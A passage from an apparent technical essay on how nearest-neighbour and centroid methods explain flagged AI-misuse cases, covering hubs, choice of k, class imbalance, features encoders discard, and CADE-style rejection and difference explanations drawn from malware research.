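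Downloaders are the answer in two of the four cases, which raises the possibility of hubs, which are stored points that turn up among the nearest neighbours of many unrelated items. *GICDM* (2026) measures this by counting how often each point appears in other points' neighbour lists. In high-dimensional data, a few points can have very high counts while many never appear. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere do not form hubs, according to *GICDM*, although *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) treats hubs as a general consequence of high dimension. Deloitte's latent space has only five dimensions, and four cases are too few to show a pattern, so hubs are probably not the explanation here. They are a more serious risk for an encoder that turns conversations into hundreds of numbers. A team can run the same count on its own stored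 cases to find any hubs, since a match to a case that is close to many unrelated items gives a reviewer little information.

### How many neighbours to count

The number of neighbours, k, often has little effect on average accuracy. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) used neighbours to explain image classifications and found that the choice of network layer affected accuracy more than k did. They chose ten neighbours for one dataset to balance accuracy against the number of examples a person has to look at.

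Counting more neighbours can reduce accuracy, because distant neighbours are less reliable. Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, classified photographs by their neighbours in the output of a pre-trained encoder. As they counted more neighbours, accuracy eventually declined, both with equal votes and with two common ways of weighting votes by distance. Their own rule weights each neighbour by its rank, roughly as 1/(2 + rank), so the tenth neighbour has much less influence than the first. With this rule, accuracy rose and then levelled off.

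These averages come from items whose correct class was available, and most of those items were probably well inside a cluster. For an item between clusters, the answer can depend on k. The freight-company account had six phishing cases, three fake invoices and one technical-support scam among its ten nearest examples. If two of the invoices were the closest examples and a large group of technical-support scams lay further out, changing k could change the class it was given.

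| Neighbours counted | Fake invoice | Credential phishing | Technical-support scam | Class named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Fake invoice |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 | Credential phishing |
| 30 | 4 | 9 | 17 | Technical-support scam |

Every row has the same account and encoder. A reviewer given only the last column might check bank details, look for stolen passwords or search for a fake helpline, depending on a setting an engineer chose months earlier. All three names are wrong, because the operator is collecting conversations.

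*An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification* (2019) describes a method that does not fix k in advance. For problems with two labels, the method widens the neighbourhood until one label leads by more than chance would explain. The required lead is larger when there are few neighbours. If neither label reaches the required lead, the method returns a question mark.

A simpler remedy is to show more than one class. "Phishing 6, fake invoice 3, technical-support scam 1" takes little more space than "phishing, 6 of 10", and it gives the reviewer a second explanation to test. A warning would also help when the leading class differs between, say, the nearest 3 and the nearest 30 neighbours.

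### Stored cases or centroids

A program can also measure the distance from the flagged item to each class's centroid and name the closest class, instead of counting neighbours. This is faster and less sensitive to odd examples. *PlayerEmbed* (2026) compared the two approaches for identifying players from their raw inputs, using an encoder trained with a proxy loss. Centroids were the most accurate in every comparison and took less than 2 seconds, while counting neighbours took between 10 and 115 seconds. The paper attributes this accuracy to the loss, which pulls each player's data into one compact cluster that an average describes well.

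Centroids also do well when examples are scarce. *FungiTastic* (2024) tested pre-trained encoders on photographs of fungi with only a few examples per species, and centroids always beat nearest neighbours. *TripletViNet* (2024) applied a triplet-trained encoder to network traffic. Classifying by the ten nearest neighbours was much less accurate than the alternatives when classes had fewer than about ten examples. This is unsurprising, because if a class has four stored examples, at least six of any ten neighbours must come from other classes. Centroids and the single nearest neighbour both worked well at every class size.

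A centroid is misleading when a class has several distinct groups. Suppose two kinds of item are labelled "phishing", and the encoder places fake bank pages at 0 on a line and messages from invented colleagues at 10. If the groups are equally large, the centroid is at 5. A flagged item at 5 would match the centroid exactly but be 5 units away from every real example. Guldemir and colleagues found that a real malware family, FakeInstaller, formed two groups.

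Another advantage of stored cases is that a reviewer can read them. Someone who reads the three nearest conversations may notice that they resemble the flagged one only in their deadlines and links. A centroid is an average and doesn't correspond to any actual conversation, so the reviewer gets only a class name and a distance and can't check the resemblance. One compromise is to choose the class by centroid and then show the nearest stored cases from that class. The display should make clear that the program chose the class before selecting the cases, because they will all have that class's label.

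### Rare and common classes

A common class supplies more neighbours simply because it has more stored examples. Callies, Ntoutsi and Zimek (2026), in *Inference-Time Prior Adaptation for Imbalanced Data Streams under Concept Drift*, set out the calculation. Let n be the number of neighbours from a class, N the number of stored examples in that class, and T the total number of stored examples. The density of the class around the item is proportional to n/N, and its overall frequency in the stored data is N/T. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two:

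> (n/N) × (N/T) = n/T

Dividing by the sum over all classes gives n/k, the plain share of neighbours. So the share estimates a probability if the flagged item comes from one of the stored classes and each class is as common among new items as in the stored data. A company's stored cases are unlikely to meet the second condition, because they reflect what its investigators looked for and how long they have been collecting each type.

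If the second condition fails, a program can replace N/T with a better estimate of how common each class is now. Callies and colleagues estimate this from recent labels. If the program instead treats all classes as equally common, it only needs to compare n/N. Suppose the company in the freight example has 40 stored fake invoices, 200 phishing cases and 1,000 technical-support scams. With ten neighbours, n/N is 3/40 = 0.075 for fake invoices, 6/200 = 0.03 for phishing and 1/1,000 = 0.001 for technical-support scams. Fake invoices now come first, whether the program uses 3, 10 or 30 neighbours.

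*Maximally informative feature selection using Information Imbalance* (2024), which predicts the severity of COVID-19 cases, uses an equivalent correction that is easier to read. It divides a class's share of the neighbours by its share of all stored cases. By this measure, fake invoices are 9.3 times as common among the ten neighbours as in the stored data, and phishing cases are 3.7 times as common.

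The same division changes how Deloitte's four attributions compare. If the stored events followed the class sizes in the paper's results, command-and-control traffic made up only about 1 per cent of the events left after excluding botnets. Its share of 0.32 would then be about 31 times what chance would give, while interrogation's higher share of 0.34 would be only 5 times. If the group had balanced the stored events across classes, both shares would be less than 3 times what chance would give. Readers therefore can't tell from the published shares alone which resemblance was stronger.

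The correction lets a single example from a rare class decide the explanation. One stray neighbour from a class with 11 examples scores 1/11, or about 0.09, which beats six neighbours from a phishing class of 200, at 0.03. If that one example is mislabelled, the explanation names the wrong class. Counting more neighbours (a larger k) helps. *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* (2023) shows that reliability depends on k multiplied by the rare class's frequency, so k has to be large enough to expect several neighbours from that class. But a larger k also brings in more distant examples. In experiments by Callies and colleagues, small values of k gave better overall accuracy, while large values gave a better balance between common and rare classes. It is probably best to show reviewers the raw counts alongside the class sizes.

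### Why a share is not a probability

Even after correcting for class sizes, the shares can be read as probabilities only if the item belongs to a stored class. Nandakumar and colleagues put "probability" in quotation marks when they wrote that a supposed new attack is more likely to be an attack of a known class when more of its neighbours come from that class. This is reasonable if the item was wrongly flagged as new. If the attack really is new, the correct probability is zero for every known class, but the shares still add up to 1 because the program divides them only among known classes.

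Wilkie and colleagues state that their system calculates class probabilities on the assumption that the item belongs to a known class, and uses a separate score for whether it does. A reviewer could similarly see "if this is a known type, most likely phishing" alongside a separate score for how well the item fits any known type.

A high score does not guarantee that the label is right. In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) trained an ordinary classifier, which does not use neighbours, on network attacks, leaving out one family at a time. On one dataset, it assigned an average of 55 per cent of the unseen attacks to a known attack family at the default confidence threshold. On another, it mostly labelled them as normal traffic, and for five of the seven families the median confidence in the chosen label was at least 99.9 per cent. Neighbour shares can fail in the same way. If a novel item lands at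 the edge of the phishing cluster, all ten of its neighbours may be phishing.

A team can interpret the share by comparing it with past cases. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) counts how many neighbours disagree with the proposed label, summed over the network's layers, and compares this with the same count for labelled items held back from training. In a version with one layer, the freight-company account has four dissenting neighbours. If 50 out of 1,000 held-back items had four or more neighbours that disagreed with their true label, the account's credibility score is 0.05. A reviewer would learn that a 6-of-10 majority is unusually weak support for a known class. But an item whose ten neighbours were all phishing would get the highest possible credibility, even if all ten were far away.

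## Why a novel item can land beside a known class

Large distances to all of an item's neighbours are a sign that something may be wrong, but a novel item can also land right beside a known class, where the distances look normal. This usually happens because an encoder trained to separate known classes needs to represent only the features that separate them. It may discard the rest, including the one that would have distinguished the new item.

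### Two features, one of them lost

Suppose we describe every account with two numbers, delivery and purpose. Delivery runs from 0 for a fake sign-in page to 4 for an emailed document. Purpose runs from 0 for quick theft of money or passwords to 5 for the long-term collection of private information. The company has two known classes, both forms of quick theft.

| Account | Delivery | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
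| Typical credential phishing | 0 | 0 |
| Typical fake invoice | 4 | 0 |
| Freight-company account | 0.2 | 5 |

When both features are used, the freight-company account is √(0.2² + 5²), or about 5.0, from the phishing centroid and 6.3 from the fake-invoice centroid. If real phishing accounts nearly always lie within 0.5 of their centroid, this account is clearly not phishing.

Now take a very simple encoder that turns each account into one number:

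> z = w₁ × delivery + w₂ × purpose

Training chooses the two weights. Every training example has a purpose of 0, so w₂ always multiplies zero and affects neither the distances between training examples nor the loss. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. The loss does not counteract this for w₂, so w₂ shrinks to zero. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, phishing is at 0, fake invoices are at 4 and the freight-company account is at 0.2.

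The latent distance to phishing has fallen from 5.0 to 0.2. The program labels the account as phishing, and a rejection test that accepts anything within 0.5 of the centroid lets it through. Both results are wrong for the same reason: they depend on z, which no longer contains the purpose. A stricter cut-off of 0.1 would catch this account, but it would also reject many real phishing accounts, and a similar scheme with a delivery of exactly 0 would still be mapped exactly to the centroid and pass.

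Without weight decay, w₂ would keep its random starting value, so whether the system detected the new purpose would depend on chance. If that value were 0.1, the freight-company account would be at 0.7, just outside the cut-off. If it were −0.04, the account would be at 0, exactly on the phishing centroid.

Training can also remove a feature that does vary. Suppose some phishers want one payroll login while others collect logins for months, and fake invoices vary in the same way. Purpose then varies within each class but doesn't help tell the classes apart. The pairwise contrastive loss penalises any distance between members of a class, so once the classes are far enough apart, training reduces the loss by shrinking w₂.

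### How far real encoders do this

Real encoders are far more complicated than this formula. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version for training data from a single domain, such as satellite photographs. If a network compresses its input as far as it can while still predicting the labels, its output contains no information about features that identify the domain and are independent of the features that identify the class. In one of the paper's examples, a model might classify Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it disregards his colour. Real training does not compress this far, so the theorem describes an extreme case.

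They tested how much of the effect remains in practice by using the distance to the nearest training images to tell known classes from unfamiliar images. The unfamiliar images came either from other domains or from classes left out of training. The table gives AUCs averaged over ten image collections.

| Encoder | Images from other domains | New classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, unchanged | 0.996 | 0.65 |
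| DINOv2 after further training on the known classes | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-50, trained with the supervised contrastive loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Training on the known classes made DINOv2 worse at recognising images that were obviously out of place, such as handwritten digits among satellite photographs, which fits the theory. But it also made DINOv2 better at noticing new classes from the same domain, so training had added useful features as well as removing some. The right-hand column is probably the better guide for AI misuse, because a new scheme usually arrives in the same kind of conversation as the old ones. Even the best result in that column, 0.78, leaves a lot of overlap.

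Poor separation may mean that the distance measure fails to use the information, not that the information is gone, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two problems in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained a linear classifier on the networks' outputs to tell known images from unfamiliar ones. The classifier had labelled examples of the unfamiliar images, which a working system would not have. It still could not fully separate the two groups on the harder test sets, so some of the information was missing, or at least not in a form that a linear classifier could use.

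Other information that could distinguish the unfamiliar images was in the latent space, but irrelevant differences obscured it. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in that space that best revealed the unfamiliar images, the AUC of a distance test rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made the test worse on others, so a team can't choose the right directions before it has seen the novel items.

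They also trained a small network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs landed among the cats, and a distance test separated dogs from the known classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The training hadn't required the network to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats. Still, "cat" is a reasonable choice for the known class that dogs most resemble. The nearest class can therefore describe a novel item fairly even when the distance test fails to detect that the item is novel.

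A stronger encoder seems to be only a partial remedy. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026), DINOv2 features improved accuracy on known classes, but the system still confidently accepted unfamiliar items that resembled a known class.

### Familiarity instead of novelty

If encoders lose so much, it is surprising that they detect novel items at all. The usual explanation, the familiarity hypothesis from 2022, is that these systems mostly detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A photograph of an unknown animal gets a low score because it triggers few of the features the network learned for known animals.

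Experiments in *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) are consistent with this. A network trained on handwritten digits rejected characters from other alphabets less reliably than images of noise. The characters share strokes with digits, so they contain more of the familiar features.

By this explanation, the freight-company account is a hard case because the familiar deadline, link and sign-in page are all present. An account that did ordinary phishing and something new in the same conversation would be hard to notice for the same reason. Conversely, a phishing conversation that breaks off before the sign-in page appears could look novel.

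Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, later looked for information that these systems fail to use. They examined the last layer of image classifiers, which scores each class by multiplying every feature by a weight for that class and adding up the results. Many weights are close to zero, so an unfamiliar image can have very unusual values for those features without changing its score much. For one ImageNet class, the average score was 8.96 for images that belonged to it and 8.14 for unfamiliar images that the network had assigned to it.

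Their remedy compares both the weighted and the unweighted features with the class averages. With this method, the similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.65 for real members and 0.37 for unfamiliar images. It had the best accuracy every time across five networks and four sets of unfamiliar images. So some of the loss happens after the encoder, and a team can undo it without retraining. But an explanation that counts neighbours in the encoder's output already avoids that last layer. The method also cannot restore a feature that the encoder has dropped.

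### Wording and language as stand-ins

An encoder can also retain a feature unrelated to misuse if that feature correlates with the labels. Suppose a company found nearly all its fake-invoice cases by investigating one Portuguese-speaking group, while its phishing cases are mostly in English. The encoder can separate the two classes by language alone. If it does, an English fake invoice will land among the phishing cases, and a novel scheme in Portuguese will land among the fake invoices, whatever its purpose. Ordinary testing won't reveal the problem if the test cases come from the same investigations.

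Similar wording, such as a deadline or a link, can also place a novel item beside a known class. Reviewers notice these details first when they compare two conversations, so the resemblance will seem convincing.

Malware offers a real example of items being placed close together because they look alike. The encoder in *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* receives each program as an image in which every byte of the file is a grey pixel. Most of its errors were between families whose images look alike. In the families Mokes and Zenpak, about 14 per cent of one family's samples and 15 per cent of the other's had their nearest example in the opposite family. An analyst cares more about what a program does, and malware authors can change a program's bytes without changing its behaviour.

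For photographs, latent distance tends to agree with human categories. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) notes that new categories are harder to detect when they are closer in meaning to the training categories, and calls the resulting confident mistakes the "familiarity trap". But animals that people put in related categories usually look alike too, which may explain the agreement. Reviewers classify misuse partly by intent, and two conversations can have nearly the same wording but opposite intents. Human and latent similarity are therefore likely to differ more for misuse than for photographs.

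### The evidence that distances carry over

People use metric learning largely because distances often remain useful for classes that the encoder has never seen. An encoder gives any input a position, rather than choosing from a fixed list of answers as a classifier does. Face-recognition systems depend on this because they have to recognise people who were not in the training data. In Roth and colleagues' tests on photographs of car models that the encoder had not seen, the nearest neighbour was still correct for about four in five.

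*Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* tested the same ability on malware in September 2026. The researchers trained a small network on 96,769 images from two collections, MalNet and MalImg. They report 453 training families, but their descriptions of the collections list only 47 and 25. The network turns each image into 256 numbers. Its loss gives each family four proxies, so it doesn't have to pull all the images in a varied family toward one point.

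The test set had 17,000 pictures from 17 other families. The researchers searched for each picture's nearest neighbour among the other 16,999. The neighbour belonged to the same family 73.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.9 per cent for guessing. For 89.5 per cent of pictures, at least one of the ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same family. Results by family ranged from 96.4 per cent for DCRat to 45.5 per cent for Injuke.

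| Training data | Test data | Nearest example correct |
|---|---|---|
| MalImg | MalImg, same families | 94.0% |
| MalNet | MalNet, same families | 71.8% |
| MalNet | MalImg | 88.5% |
| Both | 17 unseen families | 73.1% |

The table doesn't show how much of the fall from 94.0 to 73.1 per cent is due to unfamiliar families, because the two tests also differ in encoder, loss and dataset. For the 17 families, the researchers also made each picture from the first 50,176 bytes of the file instead of the whole file. An encoder tested on MalNet families it had trained on scored only 71.8 per cent, lower than the result for unseen families. Every figure also comes from a single training run.

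A bigger problem with using the 73.1 per cent to support nearest-known-class explanations is that the correct answer was always available in that test. The encoder had never seen the 17 families, but the stored examples included roughly a thousand labelled pictures of each. In the freight-company case, no stored example has the correct label, so even a perfect score on this kind of test would not show that "credential phishing" is a sensible name for the account.

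The test measures whether members of a new family land near one another, but a nearest-known-class explanation depends on where they land relative to the old families. In the two-feature example, every covert data-collection scheme that uses a fake sign-in page would land near 0.2. Its nearest neighbour would be another such scheme if the company had stored a few, and otherwise phishing. To test the explanation, the researchers would have to remove all the DCRat pictures from the stored examples, see which families the program named instead, and ask malware analysts whether those families are related.

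Even with correct labels, the encoder needed many examples. When the researchers gave it five labelled pictures from each of five new families and classified by the nearest centroid, accuracy was 45.2 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. With one picture per family, it was 33.6 per cent. Pictures from different unseen families were on average only 1.12 times as far apart as pictures from the same one, so the families overlapped heavily. Distance cut-offs work best when classes are compact and far apart, but appliedAI (2022), a German AI institute, notes that real latent spaces typically meet neither condition.

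### What happens as new classes become less familiar

Milbich, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning*, measured how quickly this ability fades, using photographs of birds, cars and shop products. They started with the standard split into training and test classes, swapped whole classes between the two sides to make them less alike, then removed classes that still resembled the other side. They measured the difference between the two sides with the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two sets of network outputs.

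The standard test for cars was easy. Its training and test classes were 8.6 apart on this measure, compared with 2.3 when the training and test sets contained the same classes. In the hardest new splits, the distance exceeded 200. As the distance grew, nearest-neighbour accuracy fell steadily for all eight training methods. Larger networks started with higher accuracy but lost it at a similar rate. On shop products, accuracy fell especially sharply for two proxy-based methods.

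The tests also weaken Roth and colleagues' finding that encoders do worse on unseen classes when they spread the training items less evenly. Milbich and colleagues, including Roth, found little sign of a consistent relationship across the harder divisions. So a team can't rely on the spread of its known classes to predict how the encoder will treat new ones.

A few labelled examples helped more. The researchers retrained only the last layer of the encoder on two or five pictures of each new class, and accuracy improved most where the new classes were least like the old ones. But a novel item arrives before anyone has recognised and labelled examples of its class.

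Most research on metric learning covers only new classes from a domain that the encoder has seen, according to *Beyond Seen Bounds* (2026). An encoder trained on chat conversations and then used on coding-agent logs would face a new domain as well as new classes, so results on new bird species are weak evidence of how well it would perform.

### When proximity should carry over

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) derived some of the conditions mathematically in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*. They studied a two-layer network after one training step on separating two classes. Let β be the direction from the average of one class to the average of the other. Training affects how the network processes a new input x only through the product β·x. If two inputs have the same product, the learned part of the network gives them the same output, and only the random starting weights can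 produce different outputs for them.

In the two-feature example, β points along delivery, so the freight-company account and a real phishing account with a delivery of 0.2 have the same product, however much their purposes differ. The theory also predicts that two new classes become easier to distinguish as they align more strongly with β in opposite directions, and harder to distinguish if they align in the same direction. A second new scheme that used fake sign-in pages would therefore tend to merge with both the freight-company scheme and phishing.

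Larger networks behaved broadly the same way. In 29 of 32 experiments on photographs of cars, birds, products and clothing, new classes formed better clusters when the training classes came from the same subject. More classes from that subject helped further, but adding all of ImageNet had no clear advantage over adding only its related classes. Yoo and colleagues removed new classes that shared a training class with another new class. This raised nearest-neighbour accuracy by 2.3 percentage points more than removing the same number of new classes at random. They trained classifiers without a triplet loss, and the correct class was again among the possible neighbours.

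This suggests that a company could add known classes that differ in the features reviewers care about. Suppose the company in the two-feature example also has labelled cases of fake staff surveys, which use a sign-in page to gather personal details for sale. They have a delivery of 0 and a purpose of 3. Surveys and phishing have the same delivery value, so an encoder has to represent purpose too in order to separate them. If it represents both features at their original scale, the freight-company account is 5.0 from phishing and 2.0 from the surveys. The program now names the surveys, which have a similar purpose to the account, but the distance of 2.0 is well outside the usual 0.5, so a reviewer can see that the account does not really fit that class either.

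More labels won't help if the new feature is missing from the encoder's input, as it was from the chats of the dating-app personas.

| Novel item | What is new | When the distance should reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Password theft through fake calendar invitations | Delivery | Usually, if the known classes differ in delivery in a similar way |
| Freight-company account | Purpose | If some known classes have similar delivery and different purposes |
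| Dating-app personas | A false claim made outside the chats | Only if the encoder also receives the app's advertising or other account data |

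## Withholding the nearest class and showing what differs

When the distance does show that an item is novel, the system can apply a rejection test, which withholds the nearest class if the item doesn't fit any known class well enough. The reviewer then has a flag but no explanation, so it helps to show how the item differs from the nearest class. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) combines these two steps in one system for malware and network attacks. Guldemir and colleagues compared their own system with this older one.

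### How CADE rejects an item

CADE trains an autoencoder with the pairwise contrastive loss as well as the usual penalty for rebuilding errors. For Android apps, the encoder turns about 1,340 features into 7 numbers. After training, a program does three things for each known class:

1. It averages the positions of the class's training examples to get the centroid.
2. It measures each example's distance to the centroid and takes the median.
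3. It measures how far each of these distances is from the median, takes the median of the differences, and multiplies it by 1.4826. The result is the median absolute deviation, or MAD.

The multiplier makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the distances follow a bell curve. A few odd examples can badly distort a standard deviation but barely change a median.

For a flagged item at distance d from a class's centroid, the program then calculates

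> score = |d − median distance| ÷ MAD

CADE repeats this for every class and keeps the lowest score. If that score is above 3.5, CADE rejects the item. Otherwise, it treats the item as known and names the class with the nearest centroid.

Each class therefore has its own limits. A tight class with a median distance of 1.0 and a MAD of 0.1 accepts items between 0.65 and 1.35 from its centroid. A looser class with a median of 2.5 and a MAD of 0.5 accepts items between 0.75 and 4.25. The lower limits are odd, because an item only 0.5 from the first centroid counts as an outlier even though it is nearer the centre than almost all the class's own members. A team copying the design could apply the test only to distances above the median.

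Very loose classes are a bigger problem. Suppose a company files its leftover cases under "other fraud", and the class has a median distance of 6 and a MAD of 2. The class accepts everything within 13 of its centroid, which could include most novel items, and an item is rejected only if no class accepts it. Having many classes also makes accidental acceptance more likely. If a novel item had a 2 per cent chance of falling within each class's limit, independently of the others, at least one of 10 classes would accept it 18 per cent of the time. With 50 classes, the figure would be 64 per cent.

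### When the test and the name disagree

CADE uses the score to test whether an item fits, but plain distance to choose the name. These can favour different classes.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance of members | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| MAD | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Distance of the flagged item | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Score | 10 | 1 |

The item is an extreme outlier for class A and an ordinary member of class B. CADE accepts it because its score for B is below 3.5, then names A because the item's distance to A (2.0) is less than its distance to B (3.0). The reviewer therefore sees the name of a class that CADE's test had ruled out. Yang and colleagues measured how well CADE finds new families, not whether it names the right known family, so their results would not have shown a conflict like this.

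One remedy is to name the class with the lowest score, here B, but that favours loose classes. An item 1.2 from A's centroid and 3.0 from B's would score 2 for A and 1 for B, so the program would name B even though the item is much closer to A and well inside A's limits. Showing both names when the two rules disagree is probably better.

Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026), in *FARM*, avoid the conflict by using one class for both steps. They divide each malware family into dense clusters and leave out stragglers. Each cluster's limit is the distance from its centroid to its furthest remaining member. An item gets the name of the cluster with the nearest centroid only if it is within that cluster's limit. If A's furthest member were at 1.4, the item at 2.0 would get no name. That prevents the wrong explanation, but the reviewer doesn't learn that the item would have fitted B.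 The limit also depends on a single example, so one mislabelled item at the edge of a cluster can raise the limit.

### Finding the features that set an item apart

For a rejected item, CADE searches for a small set of features that account for its distance from the nearest class. The freight-company account shows the idea. With delivery at 0.2 and purpose at 5, the account is 5.0 from typical phishing, which has 0 for both. Changing its delivery to 0 leaves the distance at 5.0. Changing its purpose to 0 cuts the distance to 0.2. Purpose is the feature worth showing, and the reviewer might see this line:

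> fits no known class; nearest is credential phishing; differs in purpose

The nearest class is still there, but as a point of comparison. This works only if the encoder has kept purpose.

With 1,340 features a program can't try every combination. CADE takes the training example closest to the nearest class's centroid as a reference. It skips any feature that has the same value in the item and the reference. For each remaining feature it learns a probability of copying the reference's value into the item, by minimising

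> average distance from the altered item to the centroid + λ × penalty for the features copied

The penalty keeps the list short. Copying values from a real example also keeps yes-or-no features, such as whether an app may send text messages, from taking meaningless values in between.

Most older methods for explaining classifiers look for a small change that moves an item across the boundary between two classes. Yang and colleagues found that these methods work badly on rejected items, which can be so far outside a class that no small change brings them in. The search then has no measure of progress to guide it. In CADE, any reduction in the item's distance from the class counts as progress.

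The tests of the explanations used FakeDoc, an Android malware family from the Drebin collection, and infiltration attacks from IDS2018, a collection of network traffic. In each case, the encoder's training data contained no examples of the attack. Every method replaced the same number of features.

| | FakeDoc | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest centroid, nothing replaced | 5.363 | 11.715 |
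| After replacing random features | 5.422 | 11.546 |
| After replacing features chosen by a boundary method | 3.960 | 6.184 |
| After replacing CADE's features | 0.065 | 2.349 |
| Items inside the class's limits after CADE's replacements | 97.64% | 1.41% |

For FakeDoc, the list is close to a complete account of the rejection. An average of 45 features, or 3 per cent of the total, separated each app from its nearest class, and replacing them made nearly all the apps pass the rejection test. For infiltration, CADE replaced 16 of 83 features and removed 80 per cent of the distance, but almost 99 per cent of the items still failed the test. A reviewer would have seen only part of the reason, with no sign that the rest was missing. A system could easily show whether an explanation is incomplete by rerunning the rejection test on the altered item and displaying the result.

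The distances in the table also favour CADE, because its search minimises distance and the other methods were designed for something else. The altered item may not be a program that could run. The result shows which inputs the encoder responds to, but an attacker who changed the same features in a real app might break the app.

### FakeDoc and GingerMaster

Yang and colleagues then picked one FakeDoc app at random and read its explanation. The nearest known family was GingerMaster. CADE selected 42 features, 27 of which were present in the app. Many of these concerned text messages: permissions to read, write and send them, and the command that sends them. According to outside reports, FakeDoc differs from GingerMaster mainly in signing its victims up to paid services by text message. Two less obvious permissions also fit this behavior. One lets the app send messages while the screen is locked,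 and the other lets it shut down background programs that might show the replies.

An analyst given only the name "GingerMaster" would have had the wrong family and no hint of the billing fraud. A good analyst who also had the list could probably have guessed it.

This example covers only one app, and Yang and colleagues compared the list with the reports after seeing the list. The 27 features also include Bluetooth and Wi-Fi permissions that have no clear link to the reported behavior. More importantly, the list depends on which family is nearest. If that family had also sent paid text messages, the item and the reference would have shared the messaging permissions, and CADE would have skipped them as identical. A list of differences can therefore leave out the most harmful thing an item does because the nearest class does it too. Reviewers need to see the shared features as well as the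 differences.

A second case was less informative. The nearest known family to Tinba, a trojan that attacks banking websites, was Wabot. The 45 features CADE selected included the tool used to compress the file, a setting for handling large memory addresses, and an encryption library. These features distinguish Tinba files from Wabot files, and the memory setting may help explain why Tinba gets past other detectors. But they give an analyst little reason to suspect that Tinba targets bank customers.

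Conversations are harder, because an encoder that reads text has no list of named permissions to swap. A company would first have to describe each account in terms such as "page asks for a password" or "operator stores the replies". *DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for Android malware. It trains some of the numbers in the latent space to represent labelled behaviours, such as stealing information or remote control, so the system can explain an unfamiliar app by its behaviours instead of its permissions. This requires behaviour labels for the training data, which He and colleagues note are often uncertain or missing.

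Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, propose translating features into ATT&CK techniques after the fact. They explain a score of how malicious a file is, not its distance from a class, but the translation could be used for either. Two people independently map features to techniques, and a program measures how much the techniques behind an explanation overlap with those already recorded for the file. If the explanation points to three techniques, the records list five, and two match, the overlap is 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 5) = 0.5. If none of the main features has a behavioural meaning, the display labels the explanation not interpretable. Alharbi and Syed treat high overlap as a sign that an explanation is plausible, not that it is correct, and present explanations as a guide to inspection rather than as evidence.

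### How well CADE finds new families

To test detection, Yang and colleagues left out eight Drebin families and three IDS2018 attack types, one at a time. CADE ranked the rejected items by distance to the nearest centroid, furthest first, and a simulated analyst worked down the list.

| Average F1 | Drebin | IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder without the contrastive loss | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Transcend, an earlier rejection method | 0.80 | 0.65 |
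| CADE | 0.96 | 0.96 |

These are the highest F1 scores reached at any point on each list, and a real analyst doesn't know where that point is. The ranking also doesn't use the threshold, and lowering the threshold from 3.5 to 2.0 left the Drebin score at 0.96. So the table is good evidence that CADE puts new families near the top of a list, but much weaker evidence about the rule that decides whether a reviewer sees a name.

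The margin used in training also mattered. On IDS2018, F1 was 0.72 with a margin of 5, 0.96 with 10, 0.77 with 15 and 0.98 with 20. A team can't search for the best margin this way without examples of the new attacks.

Later tests by other groups were less favourable. Guldemir and colleagues measured CADE's F1 of 0.62 on the same eight Drebin families, and the score fell from 0.86 to 0.38 as samples of the unseen family became rarer in the test. Much of the gap between 0.62 and 0.96 may arise because the lower figure was scored at a fixed cut-off and the higher one at the best point on a list. In a different test, He and colleagues used CADE to find apps that a malware detector had misclassified because known kinds of software had changed. Its average AUC was 0.645, about the same as that of the detector's own confidence (0.647), and on apps from 2020 it was 0.487, slightly worse than guessing.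 They attributed this partly to CADE's encoder being separate from the classifier it monitors. Yang and colleagues designed CADE mainly to detect new classes, so this result is a reason not to rely on it for changes within old ones.

Yang and colleagues also tested CADE on Windows malware data from the security company Blue Hexagon. They trained it on the most common families from about four months of data and tested it on the following month's.

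| Known families | New families in the test | New families detected | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 165 | 161 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 160 | 153 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 155 | 140 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The decline is worrying for a company with dozens of misuse classes. Yang and colleagues attribute it mostly to recent variants of known families. With more known families, the test contained more variants that had moved further from their families' old centroids than some new families were. The same thing happened on Drebin when the researchers left out the FakeInstaller family. CADE rejected many GingerMaster and Plankton apps because the training period contained few examples of either, and the later apps looked different.

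These count as false alarms in the scores, though an analyst might well want to know that an old family has changed. Misuse reports should likewise not present "fits no known class" to the reviewer as "new kind of misuse", because the item could equally be ordinary phishing by an operator who has changed methods, or phishing of a type the company has rarely recorded.

### Other ways to measure novelty

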